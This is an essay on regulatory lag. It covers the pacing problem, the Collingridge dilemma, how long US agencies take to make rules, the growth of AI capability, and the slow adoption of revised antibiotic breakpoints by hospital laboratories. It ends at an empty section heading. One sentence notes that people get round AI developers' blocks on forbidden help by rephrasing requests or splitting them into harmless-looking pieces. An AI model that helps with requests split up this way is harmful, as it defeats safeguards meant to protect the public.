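# Keeping regulators effective when the regulated technology improves every year

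## What it means for a regulator to keep up

Regulators set their rules, test methods and staff training at one point in time, but what they regulate keeps changing. In 2019 the College of American Pathologists, which accredits medical laboratories, asked laboratories which thresholds they used to decide whether an antibiotic will work against a bacterium. *Raising the Bar* (Simner, Rauch and colleagues, 2022) reported that between 37.9 and 70.5 per cent of US laboratories, depending on the drug, still used obsolete thresholds. Some of the replacements dated from around 2010 (Titus, 2022).

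An obsolete threshold can label a resistant bacterium as treatable, and a doctor may then prescribe a drug that fails. This is a consequence of regulatory lag, the time between a change that makes a rule inadequate and when practice follows a corrected rule. Many steps have to happen in that time, and different people carry them out.

### Four abilities

An effective regulator can see what the firms, hospitals or traders it oversees are doing, judge whether their conduct is harmful or unlawful, change rules that no longer fit, and get people to follow the changes. Any of these four abilities can fall behind while the others keep up.

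In the early 2000s, fisheries inspectors in England struggled to detect offences. Fishing boats move about and can land their catch at many places, and the inspectorates had money to check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. They relied on the fishermen's own reports, which left out or misdescribed much of the catch. Baldwin and Black interviewed staff at the responsible ministry, and point out in *Really responsive regulation* (2008) that an enforcer that cannot estimate the offences it misses cannot tell whether its methods work or whether it needs new ones. Even a perfectly chosen catch quota would not have solved this problem.

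Regulators can misjudge risks even when they have plenty of information. Many agencies now score each firm for how likely it is to break the rules and how much harm would follow, then send inspectors where the scores are highest. Baldwin and Black accept that this is a sensible way to use scarce staff, but they warn that such systems favour familiar risks and get "locked in" to the analysis their designers began with. A regulator can then keep receiving reports while its scores leave out a new danger.

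An agency may also see and judge correctly but lack the power to act. Andrew Askland gives an example from American air pollution law in his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to update its ozone limit periodically, but in the same statute it set requirements for attaining the limit that didn't allow for the limit changing. Once the agency revised the limit, those requirements no longer made sense as written, and only Congress could rewrite them.

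In the laboratories, the failure came at the last step, putting the new thresholds into use. Anyone in the field could look them up, but more than half of the laboratories using obsolete thresholds had no plans to update.

### The pacing problem

Writers on technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than law and regulation can follow. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it to ASU News, in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), as what happens when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He and two colleagues had earlier run a "Pacing Project" at the university, which led to a 2011 volume with "pacing problem" in its subtitle. The Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to most regulation of technology, credits Larry Downes with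 the best statement of the idea. Downes, who unlike most writers on the subject was rather pleased about the gap, wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

The idea that regulators struggle to keep up combines two separate claims, that technology is speeding up and that law is slowing down. For the first, Marchant points to the long exponential growth of computing power and to similar gains in reading and writing DNA. For the second, Kaal argues in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law’s Diminishing Capacity* that US agencies must now meet much heavier legal and evidentiary burdens than they once did before they can issue a rule, so a product may have changed by the time the rule is final.

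Neither trend proves that any given rule has failed, because growth curves for a whole technology don't show whether the change affects what that rule depends on. For example, a rule against electric shocks works just as well after processors double in speed.

Not every delay is a fault. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan observes that regulators often wait on purpose, because many inventions fizzle out and a rule for one of them would be wasted work. The real harms of those that survive become visible only when enough people use them, so on this view regulators must accept some lag to get the information they need. Askland argues, however, that waiting does more harm as time passes, because a technology gets "locked in" as other systems come to depend on it. A regulator who starts learning about a technology on the eve of its release will either delay it or approve it without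 enough scrutiny.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, had given that trade-off its classic form three decades before, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harm only if they know about it while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are plain, but "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

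Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 designers could have changed almost anything about the car, but no one could have foreseen how serious a problem smog and leaded petrol would become. Today the harms are well known, but so much has been built around the car that changing it would be expensive.

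Collingridge thought better forecasting could not resolve the dilemma. He favored what he called corrigibility, which means choosing the course on which a mistake will come to light quickly and be easy to undo. He also recommended keeping several technical options available so that no one technology becomes indispensable, and he wanted experts to be less dogmatic.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have priced the monitoring of air pollution, for the same reason that nobody could foresee the pollution. If prediction is hopeless, so is any estimate of what flexibility is worth. He adds that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late; people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of a petrol car. The objection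 seems right for an inventor choosing between designs. It has less force against a legislator deciding whether to put a review date in a statute, who can estimate the cost of a review without knowing what it will find.

The Technology Liberation Front calls the Collingridge dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", with more emphasis on social causes and an implied remedy of controlling technologies while they are young. It seems mistaken about both the equivalence and the remedy. Precautionary early control requires the foresight that Collingridge said people lack. The two problems can also occur separately. A regulator that could rewrite its rules overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma. In the early years it would not know what to write, and in the later years its new rule would still affect people who had arranged their lives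 and businesses around the technology. A regulator can also have a pacing problem without being ignorant, if everyone agrees on the right rule but adopting it takes too long.

### Three kinds of moving target

Regulated things change for different reasons, and the reason affects what a regulator can anticipate. Three fields have decades of experience with such changes.

Financial exchanges match buyers and sellers by computer. High-frequency trading is automated trading that profits from reacting within millionths of a second, before slower traders can. A firm that is slightly faster than its rivals takes the profit, so firms keep buying faster machines and shorter connections whether or not regulators monitor them. A regulator can guess that trading will keep getting faster, but keeping its own instruments fast enough to follow what happened is harder.

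In cybersecurity, regulators have to keep up with opponents who adapt. Attackers get into computer systems through flaws in software and mistakes by its users. When defenders close one opening, attackers look for another. A security rule can therefore lose value because everyone obeys it, since attackers stop using the method it blocks. Regulators cannot extrapolate from last year's attacks as confidently as they could from past trading speeds.

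Antimicrobial stewardship is the effort by hospitals and health authorities to use antibiotics in ways that help patients now and preserve the drugs for later. Each use of an antibiotic shifts the target population of bacteria a little towards resistance, because the drug kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. No one intends this shift, and laboratories can detect it in samples they already collect. To classify a sample, a laboratory can find the lowest concentration of the drug that stops the bacterium growing and compare it with a breakpoint, the concentration that divides susceptible from resistant.

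A breakpoint can also turn out to be wrong because people have learned something new about the drug, even if the bacteria haven't changed. Isabella Martin, who directs a hospital microbiology laboratory, told Titus that standard-setters use three kinds of data: how bacteria with and without known resistance respond to the drug, how the drug behaves in the body, and, when available, how patients fared. New findings of any of these kinds can prompt a revision.

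Artificial intelligence can show both the commercial pattern and the adversarial one. Developers release more capable models to win customers, much as trading firms buy speed. When a developer blocks requests for forbidden help, people rephrase them or break them into harmless-looking pieces. Margan claims that rules for such technologies are irrelevant by the time they come into force. How far that is true must depend on the rule, since some can be changed every year and others only when a legislature acts.

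### Levels of rule

The statute is at the top, and only a legislature can amend it. Kaal lists the usual obstacles in the United States: party gridlock, disagreement over how to update a law even among those who agree that it is outdated, and a habit of acting only after a crisis. As a result, many statutes outlive the conditions they were written for. In 1982 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that judges revise them. He did not trust agencies with the job because he expected them to do it too seldom and to listen too closely to the companies they regulate. Askland notes that most civil law countries give judges no such role and that many people in common law countries would consider it an overreach.

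Agency rules are the next level below statutes. A legislature gives an agency power over a subject, and the agency writes binding detail within that power. In the ordinary American procedure, notice and comment, the agency publishes a draft, invites the public to respond, revises the text and then issues it in final form. According to Margan, officials may spend many months or years before the first draft appears. Two variants are meant to make the process easier. In direct final rulemaking, the agency publishes a rule that takes effect unless someone objects within a set number of days, so the method suits only minor or uncontroversial changes. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first brings the affected parties together to agree on a text. Notice and comment still follows, so any time saved has to come from having fewer disputes left to resolve.

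Guidance is a document explaining how an agency interprets its own rules or what it expects to see. The agency can generally revise it without notice and comment, which makes it much quicker to change than a rule. But guidance carries less legal weight. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) classes guidelines as "soft law", meaning measures that cannot be enforced directly but sometimes create real obligations. A company that ignores guidance takes a risk, but it has not necessarily broken a rule.

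Technical standards contain the most detail, including test procedures, measurements and numerical limits. The bodies that write them are often private organisations and can set their own timetables. Some make yearly updates, and few statutes could be amended that often. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, which publishes breakpoints, is a volunteer-led body with members from the health professions, government and industry. It updates its main document on antibiotic testing every year, according to *Overview of changes in the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute Performance Standards*.

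But a private body's standard gains legal force only when an agency adopts it, and the agency sets its own schedule. Titus explains that American manufacturers seeking clearance for a testing device must apply the breakpoints of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which have not always agreed with the institute's. The FDA recognised a large number of the institute's breakpoints together only in early 2025, a step that *Major updates to FDA-recognized Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute breakpoints* (Humphries and Simner, 2025) calls unprecedented.

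## Regulatory lag: how it is measured and how large it is

After the FDA recognized those breakpoints, device makers still had to update their products and laboratories had to install the updates before hospitals' tests changed. A researcher who measures only up to the agency's decision will therefore report a shorter delay than one who measures until laboratories adopt the breakpoints, even though both are studying the same rule.

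### Four stages of delay

Regulatory lag can build up in four stages. During recognition, a rule has already become inadequate but the regulator does not yet know or accept it. During decision, the regulator drafts a correction, consults on it and makes it final. Then comes approval of tools, when someone has to clear the test kits, software or equipment that people need in order to comply. Adoption lasts until people actually follow the new rule. When each stage starts as the previous one ends, the total is their sum:

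lag = recognition + decision + approval of tools + adoption

Some rules need no new tools, so that term is zero for them. The total lag can also be shorter than the sum of its stages, because stages can overlap. For example, a manufacturer may start redesigning a product as soon as it reads the draft rule.

Most studies measure only the time an agency takes to decide, because that stage leaves dated documents. American agencies publish both the proposed and the final rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, so researchers can calculate the time between them. There is no comparable record of when an agency should have noticed a problem.

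Suppose recognition takes 12 months, decision 24, approval of tools 10 and adoption 14. The full lag is 60 months, but a study of the decision stage alone would report 24. It would also overstate the benefit of faster decisions. Halving the decision stage would appear to cut the lag by 50 per cent, when the full lag would have fallen by only 20 per cent.

Researchers can sometimes measure recognition by counting from someone else's warning. In *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed how long the Federal Aviation Administration took to begin work on a rule after each of 20 mandates from Congress and 12 recommendations from the national accident investigators. This method may still understate the delay, because an accident has often exposed the hazard before investigators recommend anything. In other fields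 there may be no warning to count from. American stock market regulators, for example, long had no single audit trail of trading across all the exchanges.

The stages after the decision can also be long. For one group of antibiotics, a 32-month delay followed after the standards body published new breakpoints. Some of the laboratories with obsolete breakpoints were about nine years behind.

### How old a rule's information becomes

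Many rules come up for review on a fixed schedule, which makes it possible to calculate how far behind they run. Suppose a regulator reviews a rule every T months and takes in everything known on that day. The revised version reaches practice L months later, so L covers decision, approval of tools and adoption. On the day the revision arrives, its information is already L months old. It stays in use for T months, until the next revision arrives, and by then its information is L + T months old. In between, the age rises by one month every month, so the average lies halfway:

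average age = L + T/2

maximum age = L + T

The same formulas give the regulatory lag. A change waits up to T months for the next review, depending on when it happens, and T/2 months on average. Practice then takes another L months to follow, so the average lag is T/2 + L months. If the next review misses the change, the lag grows by another T months.

Shortening L by a month therefore lowers the average age by a month, while shortening T by a month lowers it by only about two weeks. More frequent reviews cannot bring the average below L.

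How much an old rule has missed depends on how fast its subject moves. If some measured capability doubles every d months, then over a given age it grows by a factor of

2^(age/d)

AI is an example of a fast-moving technology. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly software work, and their length is the time a skilled person would need to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

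Take a rule with a review every 24 months and a delay of 12 months from review to practice. Its information is on average 12 + 24/2 = 24 months old. In that time the horizon doubles 24/3.6 = 6.67 times, which makes it about a hundred times as long. Just before the next revision arrives, the information is 36 months old and the horizon has doubled ten times, for a factor of 1,024. Other schedules give very different results:

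| Months between reviews (T) | Months from review to practice (L) | Average age in months | Growth over the average age | Growth over the maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 24 | 102-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 32-fold | 102-fold |
| 24 | 6 | 18 | 32-fold | 323-fold |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 12 | 12.5 | 11-fold | 12-fold |

A regulator that reviews its rule every month but takes a year to put each revision into practice does slightly worse, on average, than one that reviews its rule every year and takes six months.

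The growth by the average age is also smaller than the average growth over the whole cycle, because so much of the increase comes in the last few months before an update. In the first row, the growth factor averages about 220 over the cycle. The same schedule would be quite tolerable for a slower technology. If the capability doubled every two years, it would only have doubled by the average age.

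METR's doubling time appears fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Because the growth is exponential, even a small error matters. A doubling time 10 per cent longer would turn the hundredfold growth into 67-fold, and one 10 per cent shorter would turn it into 170-fold. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

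An AI system with a time horizon a hundred times as long is not necessarily a hundred times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For the AI systems, tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that benchmark scores may only be able to rank models, without showing how many times better one is than another.

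Models can also do better on test tasks than at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would cancel out of the growth factor, but Naam found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. If the gap is widening, the hundredfold figure is too high for real work.

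Harm is even less directly tied to the time horizon, because it depends on who uses a system, what they use it for and how well other people can defend themselves, none of which has to double when the time horizon does. The formula also doesn't show whether a rule has stopped working. Some rules, like the one against electric shocks, would still work after a hundredfold increase, but a rule that relies on a task being too hard for a machine might fail after a very small one.

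### How long agencies take

Twelve months from review to practice is optimistic for American regulation. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined a random sample of 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies issued between January 2006 and May 2008. The average time from the start of work to the final rule was just over four years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) averaged just over one year, the Department of Transportation just over three, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half and the FDA seven. An SEC rule on electronic forums for shareholders took eight months, while an FDA rule on drug labelling for physicians took nearly 14 years.

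GAO acknowledged that sixteen rules cannot represent the whole government. The starting dates were the agencies' own best estimates, and staff had sometimes worked on the same issues for years before the official start. A fuel economy standard for light trucks, for example, drew on decades of earlier rulemaking. A rule's size or complexity did not explain most of the variation in how long rules took, since some minor rules took about as long as major ones.

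GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) studied a single agency in more depth. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010, taking an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months) for each. The fastest took 15 months, and the slowest, a standard on construction scaffolds, took 19 years. On average, 39 of the 93 months came after OSHA published its proposal, so a study that started counting at the proposal would have missed more than half of the time.

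OSHA has to do an unusual amount of work before it can propose a standard. Courts require it to show, industry by industry, that employers have the technical means to meet the standard and can afford it. Staff collect much of the evidence by visiting workplaces, generally only where the employer agrees to let them in. Designing an industry survey and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year.

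The agency's average time to complete a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. Congress or the courts had set time frames for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. The deadlines may explain only part of the difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures.

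A quick decision does not guarantee a short lag. OSHA's fastest standard, a 1989 update of its limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances, took 15 months, but a court later struck it down completely. It still counts as fast in the statistics, even though employers ended up with no lasting duty to follow the new limits.

Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a newer, lower figure from a study by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Economically significant rules, generally those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, took about 2.5 years from their first listing in the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at EPA. The average was over four years when an agency published an advance notice, which asks for views before there is a proposal. Legal Planet cautions that the notice may not cause the delay, since agencies may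 use it mainly for complicated or contentious rules. The lower overall figure does not show that rulemaking has sped up since GAO's studies, because the samples differ and the agenda listing may come well after work has started.

Even 2.5 years is a long time at the pace of METR's trend. If L were 30 months, allowing no time for tools or adoption, a rule reviewed every two years would rest on information that was 42 months old on average. Over 42 months, the time horizon would grow more than three-thousandfold if the trend lasted that long, but nobody knows whether it will.

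### The ossification debate

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity proposed an explanation for slow rulemaking that became known as the ossification thesis. He argued that since the later 1970s the courts, Congress and the White House had added so many requirements to the notice-and-comment procedure that it had become rigid. As a result, he argued, agencies took too long to make rules that the public needed, or avoided making them. For comparison, he used the Federal Trade Commission, which in the 1960s had generally needed one to two years to get from a proposal to a final rule. He thought an average rule might take five years by the time he wrote.

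In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) measured how long the Department of the Interior took to finish every notice-and-comment rule it issued between 1950 and 1990. The roughly 2,700 rules covered subjects such as public land, national parks and endangered species. Before 1976 the department finished about 90 per cent of its rules within a year of proposing them. From 1976 on it finished only 65 per cent within a year, and needed about two years to reach 90 per cent.

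So rulemaking did slow down, but it rarely became as slow as McGarity feared. Only 17 rules, less than one per cent of the total, took five years or more. The share of the department's proposals that became final rules barely changed, going from nearly 89 per cent to nearly 88. In their earlier study of all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) concluded that their results "largely disconfirm" the thesis. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although that effect might fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time.

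Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had tested the wrong claim. He admitted that supporters of the thesis, himself included, had often stated it too broadly. He argued that it applies only to controversial, high-stakes rules, of which there are about a hundred a year across the government, so an average over thousands of routine rules can't show whether it is true.

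Pierce also objected that the Interior study measured time only from the proposal. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues had found that in 90 rulemakings on toxic air pollution, EPA spent an average of four years working on a rule before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce explained that agencies do so much work before the proposal because courts throw out a final rule that the proposal did not adequately foreshadow. He applied the EPA ratio to Interior's rules and concluded that those described as finished "within two years" had actually taken six to eight.

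That calculation seems too strong. Standards for toxic air pollution need a great deal of scientific groundwork, and there is little reason to think a rule about leasing public land needs it in the same proportion. His point about high stakes is more convincing, and the Interior data support it. Between 1974 and 1990 the Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year. It finished slightly less than 60 per cent of its rules under the Endangered Species Act in that time, and the politics of those rules are often fierce and the evidence complex. But Pierce conceded that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of economically significant rules. The existing studies mostly looked at one rule or a handful.

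Researchers tend to write case studies about notoriously slow rules, which makes delay look worse than it usually is. Johnson, who studied the question empirically, noted that academics often supported claims about delay with decade-old research on just two agencies, OSHA and the Federal Trade Commission. It is also hard to identify the cause of a delay from a case study. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that White House review may look responsible when the cause was a dispute inside the agency. In 1992, Kerwin and Furlong examined 150 EPA rules and found barely any association between White House review and how long a rule took.

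Counting only finished rules understates the lag, because slower rules are more likely to be unfinished when the researcher stops counting. OSHA began work on a standard for silica dust in 1997 and had not finished it by 2010, so GAO's 93-month average left it out. Statisticians can correct for this by entering such a rule as "at least 13 years". The Interior study used a method that allows this correction, but it left out withdrawn proposals because agencies did not reliably report when they had dropped them. It also could not count rules that officials never proposed because they expected a fight, even though these are the rules ossification would prevent.

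A routine American rule can reasonably be expected to take a year or two from proposal to final text. A contested rule about an important new technology seems more likely to take four years or more of agency work, although there is little evidence on such rules. Neither estimate includes the time before the agency recognises the problem or the time people need afterwards to adapt to the rule.

### When waiting is worth it

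Some of the extra time goes into making rules better, or at least better explained. Yackee and Yackee found that the average length of the National Park Service's final rules rose from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 afterwards. Part of the increase came from answering the public's comments. In a 1959 rule, the agency said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", and did not specify what they were or whether any had been presented.

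Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, goes further and argues that a regulator facing a new technology should often wait deliberately. He borrows from finance the idea of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that can wait for news before building a factory has a valuable option, which it gives up once it starts building. A regulator can likewise act now or wait to use its authority until it knows more. On this view, a new rule's benefits must make up for the flexibility the regulator gives up.

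Rinehart adds that a regulator who waits can still act, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI, and regulators also have general powers such as consumer protection and product recalls. OSHA's experience gives this some support. After a holiday crowd crushed a shop worker, the agency did not need a special rule about crowds to cite the employer in 2009, because it could use the general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Rinehart also concedes that the government's option to wait creates uncertainty for companies, many of which would rather have a clear rule.

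Suppose a rule would cost 100, in whatever units, and would take effect at once. There is a 30 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it will do 150 of damage over the next two years and 500 after that unless a rule stops it. If the regulator waits two years, it will know by then whether the technology is harmful. The expected damage in the meantime is 0.3 × 150 = 45. The regulator then adopts the rule only if the technology is harmful, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30. The expected total is 75, compared with 100 for acting now, so waiting is better.

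If the regulator learns nothing in those two years, it faces the same choice as before and still adopts the rule. The total is then 45 + 100 = 145, which is worse than if it had acted at the start.

Waiting also fails if the regulator does learn but the harm is irreversible, meaning that no later rule can stop it once it has begun. The expected damage is then 0.3 × 650 = 195, almost twice the cost of acting at once. Even if the harm is reversible, waiting can be the worse choice if the rule becomes more expensive in the meantime, as Collingridge expected. With these numbers, that happens once the later rule would cost more than about 183.

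Waiting makes sense only if the regulator learns something in the meantime and can still halt or undo the harm. Rinehart accepts the need to learn, since he describes authority held for use "when there is new information". But that information comes only if someone runs tests or collects reports of what has gone wrong. He is less convincing about irreversible harm. He writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but that can be right only if the warning comes early enough for someone to act on it.

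Slow rulemaking makes an early warning harder to use. An agency that waits two years and then begins a four-year rulemaking will not have a rule for six years. If the damage grows every year, the wait adds the damage from the fifth and sixth years, which are the worst of the six. The agency can avoid much of this by gathering evidence and drafting the rule while it waits, so that only the final decision remains when the information it needs arrives.

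## Antimicrobial stewardship: a threshold followed from new evidence to the hospital laboratory

Breakpoints are a kind of rule that researchers can follow through most stages of regulatory lag, because standards bodies, regulators and laboratories have recorded dates or answered surveys along the way. Hospitals need breakpoints for antimicrobial stewardship, which in practice means choosing a suitable drug for each patient and getting the timing, dose and length of treatment right, according to GAO's *Antibiotic Resistance* (2020).

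When a laboratory reports that a drug will work, doctors prescribe it, and each prescription favours bacteria that can survive the drug. If enough hospitals follow the same stewardship advice for long enough, the advice becomes wrong. Cutting out unnecessary prescriptions slows this process but cannot stop it, because necessary prescriptions also select for resistance.

Simner and colleagues asked laboratories about seven revised breakpoints, only three of which were revised in response to the spread of resistance. The other four were revised because of better data on how the drug behaves in the body or on patient outcomes, and would have been needed even with perfect stewardship.

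### What a breakpoint does

A laboratory can grow the patient's bacterium in a row of small wells, each with twice as much antibiotic as the one before. The lowest concentration that prevents growth is the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC. The laboratory compares the MIC with the breakpoint and reports a category the doctor can act on, such as "susceptible" or "resistant".

Meropenem belongs to the carbapenems, a class of antibiotics that doctors usually hold back for serious infections. In 2010 the standards body, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), lowered the meropenem breakpoints for the Enterobacterales, a large group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Comparison of Carbapenem-Nonsusceptible Enterobacterales and Pseudomonas aeruginosa Rates*, set out the old and new values:

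| MIC of meropenem (mg per litre) | Before 2010 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | susceptible | susceptible |
| 2 | susceptible | intermediate |
| 4 | susceptible | resistant |
| 8 | intermediate | resistant |
| 16 or more | resistant | resistant |

The new thresholds reclassified a bacterium with a meropenem MIC of 4 directly from susceptible to resistant. A laboratory that still uses the old thresholds will measure the MIC correctly but report that meropenem should work.

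### From the standards body to the laboratory

CLSI acts first, but it can be late because the evidence it needs arrives late. Data on patients' outcomes are the most persuasive and the hardest to collect. Gupta and colleagues note that few clinical studies still support the new carbapenem breakpoints, and one they cite had only 71 patients. Nobody seems to have estimated how long the old breakpoints had been wrong by 2010.

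The FDA then decides whether to recognise the revision. Simner and colleagues estimate that this step took one to three years for the breakpoints they surveyed, though exact dates before 2018 are unavailable. Part of the delay arose because the FDA kept its breakpoints in each drug's official labelling until late 2017, so it could not update a breakpoint until someone revised the label. The agency also needed supporting data, which often had to come from the drug's manufacturer.

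The next step depends on the company that makes the testing machine. More than 95 per cent of the US laboratories in the survey used automated systems for each of the drugs. To change a breakpoint on a machine already on sale, the maker has ordinarily had to send the FDA new data and get a new clearance. The branch of the agency that handles this is separate from the one that recognises breakpoints. A new machine must use current breakpoints when the FDA clears it, but no rule requires the maker to update it afterwards. Titus reports that an update takes about a year at best and has sometimes taken a decade.

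Makers of testing systems have reasons to delay updating breakpoints. They must pay for the new data, and the work takes staff away from developing faster tests. An update can also narrow the range of bacteria for which a system is cleared, as the American Society for Microbiology's *Regulatory Hurdles for Updating Breakpoints* (2024) explains. The article's author works for bioMérieux, which makes one of the main testing systems. Before 2007 the FDA cleared many systems for broad categories such as "clinically significant gram-negative bacilli", which it no longer allows. A maker that seeks clearance for the new breakpoint of cefazolin, a common antibiotic, starts from the organisms on the drug's label, which for this group of bacteria are only *E. coli* and *Proteus mirabilis*. It can get a somewhat wider claim with more data, but it loses the old broad claim, which it could have kept by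 leaving the obsolete breakpoint in place.

The FDA thought customers would demand current breakpoints and that this would be incentive enough. Simner and colleagues doubt it, because many laboratories don't know their breakpoints are out of date, no competing product was up to date for every drug, and replacing a testing system is a daunting job. Their doubts seem justified, since a laboratory that believes its breakpoints are current has no reason to demand an update.

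The last step falls to the laboratory. If the maker has a cleared update, staff must install it and check that it works. If not, federal rules let the laboratory apply the new breakpoint itself after running a validation study that compares the machine's results with those of a reference method. The study requires staff time, expertise and a collection of suitable bacteria, which small hospitals may lack.

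### How many laboratories fell behind

Simner and colleagues attached a voluntary questionnaire to a routine quality exercise that the College of American Pathologists sent to 2,296 laboratories in June 2019. Of these, 1,490 replied, 1,258 in the United States and 232 elsewhere. The American range of 37.9 to 70.5 per cent combines revisions of very different ages, and laboratories abroad did better on every one of them:

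| Antibiotic (bacteria) | Year CLSI revised the breakpoint | Obsolete, US laboratories | Obsolete, other laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meropenem (Enterobacterales) | 2010 | 37.9% | 20.3% |
| Ceftriaxone (Enterobacterales) | 2010 | 38.3% | 17.7% |
| Ceftazidime (Enterobacterales) | 2010 | 40.7% | 18.4% |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam (*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*) | 2012 | 47.5% | 23.9% |
| Imipenem (*Acinetobacter baumannii*) | 2014 | 53.2% | 23.6% |
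| Levofloxacin (Enterobacterales) | 2019 | 70.0% | 43.7% |
| Ciprofloxacin (Enterobacterales) | 2019 | 70.5% | 40.8% |

Almost four in ten American laboratories had not adopted changes from 2010. This is more serious than the 70.5 per cent figure, which is the most likely to be quoted but the least alarming, because CLSI had revised that breakpoint only months earlier.

Laboratories reported their own practice, and some probably reported it incorrectly. Up to about an eighth said they were unsure which breakpoint they used, and many assumed that an FDA-cleared machine updates itself. Laboratories with obsolete breakpoints may also have been less willing to answer. The College accredits only 44 per cent of American clinical laboratories and holds them to a higher standard than the legal minimum, so the national figures may well have been worse.

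The survey answers suggest that the machines kept many laboratories from applying current breakpoints. At the time, the Phoenix system had FDA clearance for most of the breakpoints in the survey, while the clearances of its two main rivals were less complete. Among American laboratories, 87.7 per cent of Phoenix users applied the current meropenem breakpoint, compared with 63.3 per cent of Vitek 2 users and 55.9 per cent of MicroScan users. Vitek 2 users were also more likely to be up to date abroad, where 82 per cent applied the current ceftriaxone breakpoint, compared with 61.3 per cent in the United States. Several makers sold the same system with current breakpoints abroad and obsolete ones in America.

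Laboratories with no update under way gave their reasons in 513 comments. They blamed the manufacturer in about half of the comments and cited a lack of staff, time or other resources in almost a quarter. In about 13 per cent, they said they had overlooked the change or not known about it. Only four comments came from laboratories that did not want to update.

The old breakpoints may have stayed in use even where the equipment could apply the new ones. Richter, Dominguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of MicroScan and VITEK 2 systems*, tested 200 bacterial samples on both machines, whose software still had the pre-2010 meropenem breakpoint. When they applied the current breakpoint to the machines' readings, each machine's results agreed with the reference method 99.5 per cent of the time. But under the new ceftazidime breakpoint, the Vitek 2 reported five of 87 resistant samples as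 susceptible, and its test card did not include concentrations low enough for the current cefazolin breakpoint. Some updates therefore need a new product rather than just a change of software. Two of the five researchers worked for bioMérieux, which makes the Vitek 2.

Many hospital laboratories took years to adopt the 2010 carbapenem breakpoints. *Trends in resistant Enterobacteriaceae and Acinetobacter species*, a study of American hospital patients, cites earlier research in which only five of 25 community hospitals had adopted them by the end of 2012. Redell and Tillotson (2022), in *The Practical Problem With Carbapenem Testing and Reporting Accurate Bacterial Susceptibilities*, describe a survey of Californian hospitals from 2015 and 2016. Of the 128 laboratories that answered, 72 per cent had switched, taking a median of 55 months and a maximum of 68. These times exclude laboratories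 that had still not switched, so they understate the typical delay.

### What the delay may have cost

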